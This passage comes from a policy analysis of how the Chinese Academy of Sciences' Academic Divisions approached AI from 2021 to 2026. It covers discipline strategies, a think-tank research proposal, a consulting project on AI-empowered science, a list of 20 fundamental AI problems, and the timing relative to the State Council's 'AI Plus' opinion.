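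The 2021 text on ethics education may have little to do with AI. The Chinese term for scientific morality (科学道德) usually refers to the conduct of researchers, including plagiarism and fraud, so a text with "ethics" in its title is not necessarily advice on AI. The Divisions seem to link science ethics closely with researchers' conduct. For the Divisions' seventieth anniversary, the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) ran an interview with Hu Haiyan that paired the governance of science ethics with the selection of talented people.

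### AI in the 2035 discipline strategies

The Divisions' long studies of scientific fields treat AI as part of information science. A group led by the academician Liu Ming wrote the information science volume in the series that looks ahead to 2035, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国信息科学2035发展战略* (China Information Science 2035 Development Strategy). The group formed in March 2019 and completed its research report in February 2021. It then spent two years consulting other scientists and revising the text, and Liu signed the preface in May 2023.

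Liu's group judges Chinese information science to be large but not yet strong, and behind the leading Western countries in major original work. The group is more cautious about the field than Zhang's team was about AI. It chooses 15 priorities for the period to 2035. Two are directly about AI: the core theory and technology of brain-inspired intelligence, and the basic theory and methods of AI. Others would support AI or apply it, including chips with very high computing power and groups of autonomous machines that work together.

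Brain-inspired computing thus remained on the scientists' agenda, but as one of 15 research directions and no longer as the basis for a national industry. The named priorities do not include large language models, even though ChatGPT had been out for about six months when Liu signed the preface. The omission is probably because the main research had ended two years earlier. The safety of AI systems is not a priority either, and the closest item concerns the architecture and security of computer networks. To support the research, the group asks for more original work, better funding for talent, new experimental platforms and a wider range of funding sources.

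In the overview of the series, *中国学科及前沿领域2035发展战略总论* (a general account of the strategies for all the fields), Zheng, Du and colleagues draw on 38 projects and use AI as one example of a technology that changes other disciplines. They observe that new technologies raise important ethical problems and that trustworthiness has become an important part of governing science. But the four policy recommendations at the end of their summary cover institutional barriers, basic research, talent and shared platforms, not ethics.

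## Reports on AI in science and on AI as a discipline, 2024 to 2026

The academicians' most recent public work on AI is mainly about how researchers should use AI and what sort of field AI has become. It came out while the academy's advisory role was changing. CAS had aimed to be a national science think tank since at least 2000. In 2024 it proposed building a high-level think tank for science and technology by 2030, and in 2025 it gained the official title of "National S&T Think Tank".

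The Divisions lead this work, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences divides into four areas (policy advice, academic work, scientific culture and public science), each under one of the Divisions' committees. The four committee chairs presented their plans at the press conference of 9 July 2026. The plans for policy advice include the renamed book series, while those for the other areas include a forum on frontier science, an exhibition about scientists' lives and lecture tours by members. Most of the publicly visible new effort is therefore aimed at scientists and the public, not at political leaders. The academy's account of the event names no report on AI.

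On the same day, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke to members of both national academies in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences has since included its advisory role in its own targets, and one of its six goals for 2030 is to make full use of the think tank, according to Lu Chengkuan's *CAS Releases Its 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

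### The proposal on responsible research

In September 2025 the academy issued a proposal on responsible think-tank research. Wang Zhenyu, an official at the research support centres under the Divisions, described it at a meeting in Beijing that December. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scholars, Industry Insiders Call for a Responsible, Scientific, Credible Think Tank Research* (2025), the proposal aims to standardise the values of Chinese think tanks and the way they manage their results. Wang said it deals with multiple reports on the same topic, confused authorship and the use of AI.

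Competition for leaders' attention naturally produces duplicate reports. If several papers draw on one study, a leader may take them for independent advice. Unclear authorship is a related problem, because an official cannot weigh a report properly without knowing who wrote it.

Wang did not explain what the proposal allows writers to do with AI. At the same meeting Wei Xinqiang, an economist at the China National Petroleum Corporation's research institute, suggested that AI could gather information and analyse data, but that people should do the strategic thinking and present the conclusions. Wei also wanted researchers to check open-source data against other datasets and to interview experts.

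Wang mentioned no penalties for teams that ignore the proposal, whereas the engineering academy can penalise the leaders of failed projects.

### The consulting project on AI-empowered research

The Divisions' main public study of AI in this period is a consulting project on AI-empowered scientific research (人工智能赋能科学研究). Its discipline group, whose name suggests that the project has other groups, published a ten-page paper in the academy's *Bulletin* in June 2026. Science Press published a book on the same subject that year under the name of the Divisions' AI consulting group.

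The group signed the paper as a body, so the byline does not show which academician led the work or who wrote the text, even though a proposal nine months earlier had complained of confused authorship. The project's start date does not appear to be public. The group was still working on the paper on 12 June 2026, when it consulted two online sources, and the press conference followed less than a month later.

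The paper directly follows the *Preface of National Think Tank in Science and Technology* (2026), which opens the journal's "AI Empowers Scientific Research" column.

The group's subject is what AI consists of as a discipline. The question has practical consequences in China, where the state's catalogue of disciplines governs which degrees universities may award. The group looks at AI from four angles: its theories and methods, the forms that intelligence takes, its links with other disciplines, and its uses. From these it builds a framework with four parts:

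- the foundational disciplines that support AI
- a core body of knowledge
- the major forms of intelligence
- extensions of the field into applications

The group's citations suggest that it sees the field broadly. They start with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and include early neural networks, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, and Rodney Brooks's argument that robots can act intelligently without an internal model of the world. The latest technical works cover large language models and agents that combine reasoning with action. By contrast, Zhang Bo's team had treated AI mostly as an industry.

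The group's definition of the discipline includes ethics and governance, alongside theories, methods, systems and applications, but neither is one of the four parts of the framework. Only one of the 13 works in the reference list, a 2021 survey of large general-purpose models, has "risks" in its title. The group may regard ethics as part of the core knowledge. Even so, a university that planned a department around the four parts could easily leave ethics to an optional course.

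The recommendations, also grouped under four headings, are to strengthen the foundations of the discipline, integrate it more deeply with others, support applications more, and improve the training of specialists. These would suit almost any young field. Their main effect, if they have any, will probably be on how universities organise teaching and research posts.

Other articles in the June issue are easy to mistake for results of the project. One defines AI for science and cites the project's book. It recommends better data, trustworthy research tools, open-source collaboration and "agile and secure governance", giving governance more prominence than the discipline group does. Another, on astronomy, finds that China has been slow to organise different kinds of astronomical data, that its astronomers and AI specialists work together too little, that its telescopes respond too weakly to events,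 and that the AI models are hard to interpret. It favours a national special project in which research institutes, universities and companies would do most of the work, with foreign partners in a supporting role.

Both articles appeared under their writers' own names, and neither abstract mentions the consulting project. The astronomy article is therefore best read as advice from specialists on their own field, not as a report from the Divisions.

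Individual academicians want broader changes than the discipline group does. The mathematician E Weinan told a congress in Beijing in August 2026 that AI for science had entered its "second half", in which the task is to restructure the whole research system instead of building more tools. CASAD's *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* (2026) presents this as one member's speech. E also chairs the academic committee of Beijing's AI for Science Institute, so he has a professional stake in the change he describes.

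### Twenty problems for the years to 2035

In October 2026 the *Bulletin* published a list of 20 fundamental scientific problems in AI. The list appeared under the same column title as the discipline paper, but it came from the academy's Working Group for Artificial Intelligence Advancement rather than the Divisions, according to the contents page of issue 10 (Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026). Sina's *CAS Proposes 20 Fundamental Scientific Problems in AI* (2026), a repost from an anti-ageing industry group, gives the full table of problems and says that experts from ten fields within the academy chose them.

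| Field | Problems |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1. The limits of AI's abilities; 2. Symmetry and broken symmetry in large models; 3. A theory of robots and other embodied AI; 4. How intelligence in complex systems evolves and stays in step with human thinking |
| Computer science | 5. Turing machines that adapt to their surroundings; 6. New computing systems for open environments; 7. Quantum Turing machines |
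| Brain science | 8. Networks with brain-like structure; 9. Brain-like learning that uses little energy; 10. Reading meaning from neural signals |
| Control science | 11. Shared representations for different kinds of data; 12. Safe, trustworthy and controllable systems; 13. Interpretable systems of people, machines and their environment |
| Cognitive science and psychology | 14. Trustworthy AI modelled on human self-monitoring; 15. Shared understanding and empathy between people and machines |
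| Scientific discovery | 16. Finding new concepts and exploring open questions |
| Digital systems | 17. Attack and defence in cyberspace |
| Physical systems | 18. Causal models that work across scales |
| Living systems | 19. Designing biological systems through ordinary language, with rules on ethics and safety |
| Society | 20. Culture and governance where people and machines mix |

The first 15 problems are about rebuilding the theory of AI with the help of other disciplines. The last five start from difficult applications, where failures should show what the next generation of AI needs. The working group thinks that today's approach, which relies on large amounts of data and computing power, struggles with open and fast-changing problems. It therefore looks for alternatives in mathematics, brain science and new kinds of computer. Zhang Bo's team had wanted to centre the national effort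 on brain-inspired computing, which is now the subject of problems 8 and 9.

This is a reasonable way to spread research money, but a weak basis for predicting where progress will come from. Li Qihu's team had made a similar bet in 2021, just before the rapid rise of large language models. The working group also finds that current AI systems cannot discover unknown problems for themselves, form testable hypotheses and plan the experiments, a conclusion that needs similar care. Researchers had already reported in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models were finding new results on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Erdős had chosen those problems, so the results do not refute the working group's point about discovering new ones.

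Safety has a clearer place here than in Zhang's report or the 2035 discipline strategy. Problem 12 is about when dangerous behaviour emerges in what a system writes and controls. The working group wants to find the critical conditions for such risks and to build safety limits into how models learn and how developers evaluate them. Problem 13 is about tracing the decisions of people and machines that work together, so that others can explain those decisions.

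Problem 14 is how to build AI systems that, like people, can notice and correct some of their own mistakes. The working group sees this ability as a path to trustworthy general AI. Such a system might catch many errors, but if its judgement is faulty, its check on that judgement may be faulty in the same way, so outside tests would still be necessary. None of the 20 descriptions mentions AI systems deceiving their developers or resisting correction, both central concerns in much of the research on advanced AI.

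Two of the application problems also involve safety. The working group wants trustworthy reasoning for AI systems that attack and defend computer networks, and ethical and safety rules for AI that helps design drugs, crops and cells. It also worries that recommendation algorithms and recycled AI-generated content are making culture more uniform.

The same issue has a strategy paper by Pan Jiaofeng, Zhang Feng and Wu Jing on AI for scientific research, with recommendations for developing it. They signed as individuals, so it is an ordinary journal paper, although Pan, as president of the Institutes of Science and Development, is closer to the Divisions than most authors.

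### Work on AI safety

As of December 2026, the Divisions do not appear to have made public any consultative report devoted to AI safety. Judging by the titles, the working group's list is the only item in the October issue of the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* that deals with safety at any length. The July contents list includes articles on the large general-purpose model industry, connected cars and AI in forestry, but no title on AI safety.

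This is weak evidence about what leaders have read, because confidential reports do not appear in a journal and the book series runs several years late. Scientists close to the subject do write about safety outside the two academies' reports. In March 2026 the computer scientist Li Guojie, a member of the engineering academy, published a journal article that classifies AI risks using decidability, the theory of which questions a computer can settle at all.

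### "AI Plus" and the order of dates

Before any of these 2026 papers came out, the State Council had listed science first among six areas for AI in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*, dated 21 August 2025. The other five are industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. In science, the State Council wanted new ways of doing research with AI, faster progress towards major discoveries, and more cooperation between disciplines. It also asked for research into how AI affects human judgement and ethical norms.

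Several of its requests resemble what the academy and the Divisions published a year or so later:

| Subject | State Council, August 2025 | CAS and the Divisions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for research | Large scientific models, smarter facilities, open datasets | The academy's five-year plan: a scientific model called Panshi, AI scientist systems, text collections and data centres |
| Basic theory | Several technical routes and new model architectures | The 20 problems: alternatives from mathematics, brain science and computing |
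| Disciplines | A better mix of academic disciplines and degree subjects | The discipline group: a framework for AI |
| Safety | Action on black-box models, hallucinations and discrimination, with monitoring and emergency response | The 20 problems: research on control, interpretability and self-correction |

The papers published in 2026 cannot have shaped an opinion from 2025. The consulting project might have, if it started early enough and sent advice to leaders before publishing. If it ran for a year, like the project in the 2016 application form, it began only a couple of months before the State Council acted, leaving little time to influence the opinion.

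Researchers at the academy had been discussing the subject for longer. Wang and Miao (2023), in *Novel paradigm of AI-driven scientific research*, wrote about AI for science in the *Bulletin* soon after ChatGPT appeared. The journal received their manuscript on 7 April 2023, one day after the date in its reference number. Yu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *A new scientific research paradigm driven by AI and its applications*, expected research to move from automating tasks to building models and then to more intelligent systems. Their article came out in early 2025, but its reference number contains the date 11 April 2023, so they had probably submitted a first version almost two years earlier.

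The closest match is in Yang, Li and Xiao (2024), *Basic Characteristics of AI-Empowered Scientific Research and Trends in Policy and Management*. A year before the opinion, they urged China to do more strategic research and national planning on AI for science, increase policy support and funding, and cooperate with other countries. Yang, Li and Xiao all worked at the Institutes of Science and Development, so their ideas could have reached officials through the academy's advisory work.

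But Yang and colleagues drew partly on policy trends abroad, which officials could follow on their own. DeepMind's AlphaFold had shown in 2021 that AI could predict protein structures accurately, and scientists in many countries drew similar conclusions from it. The United States, Britain and Japan introduced strategies for AI in science in October and November 2025. The State Council's opinion mentions neither CAS nor the Divisions, and makes the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning ministry, responsible for coordination.

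The dates fit better with the government influencing the Divisions than the reverse. The State Council asked for changes to academic disciplines in August 2025, and in March 2026 the national five-year plan called for the government to deepen and extend "AI Plus". The Divisions' project published its framework for a discipline in June 2026. The discipline group had good reasons to choose a topic that leaders already cared about, though it may have chosen the topic before they spoke.

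The academy's own plan is harder to date relative to the opinion, because it took two years to write. The academy must have started around September 2024, before the opinion, but it could have added the chapter on AI at any time before September 2026. In that chapter the academy assigns itself much of the infrastructure that the State Council wants for science, along with an AI platform for managing research across all of CAS. Following advice to spend more on AI for science would therefore also mean spending more on work that the academy plans to do.
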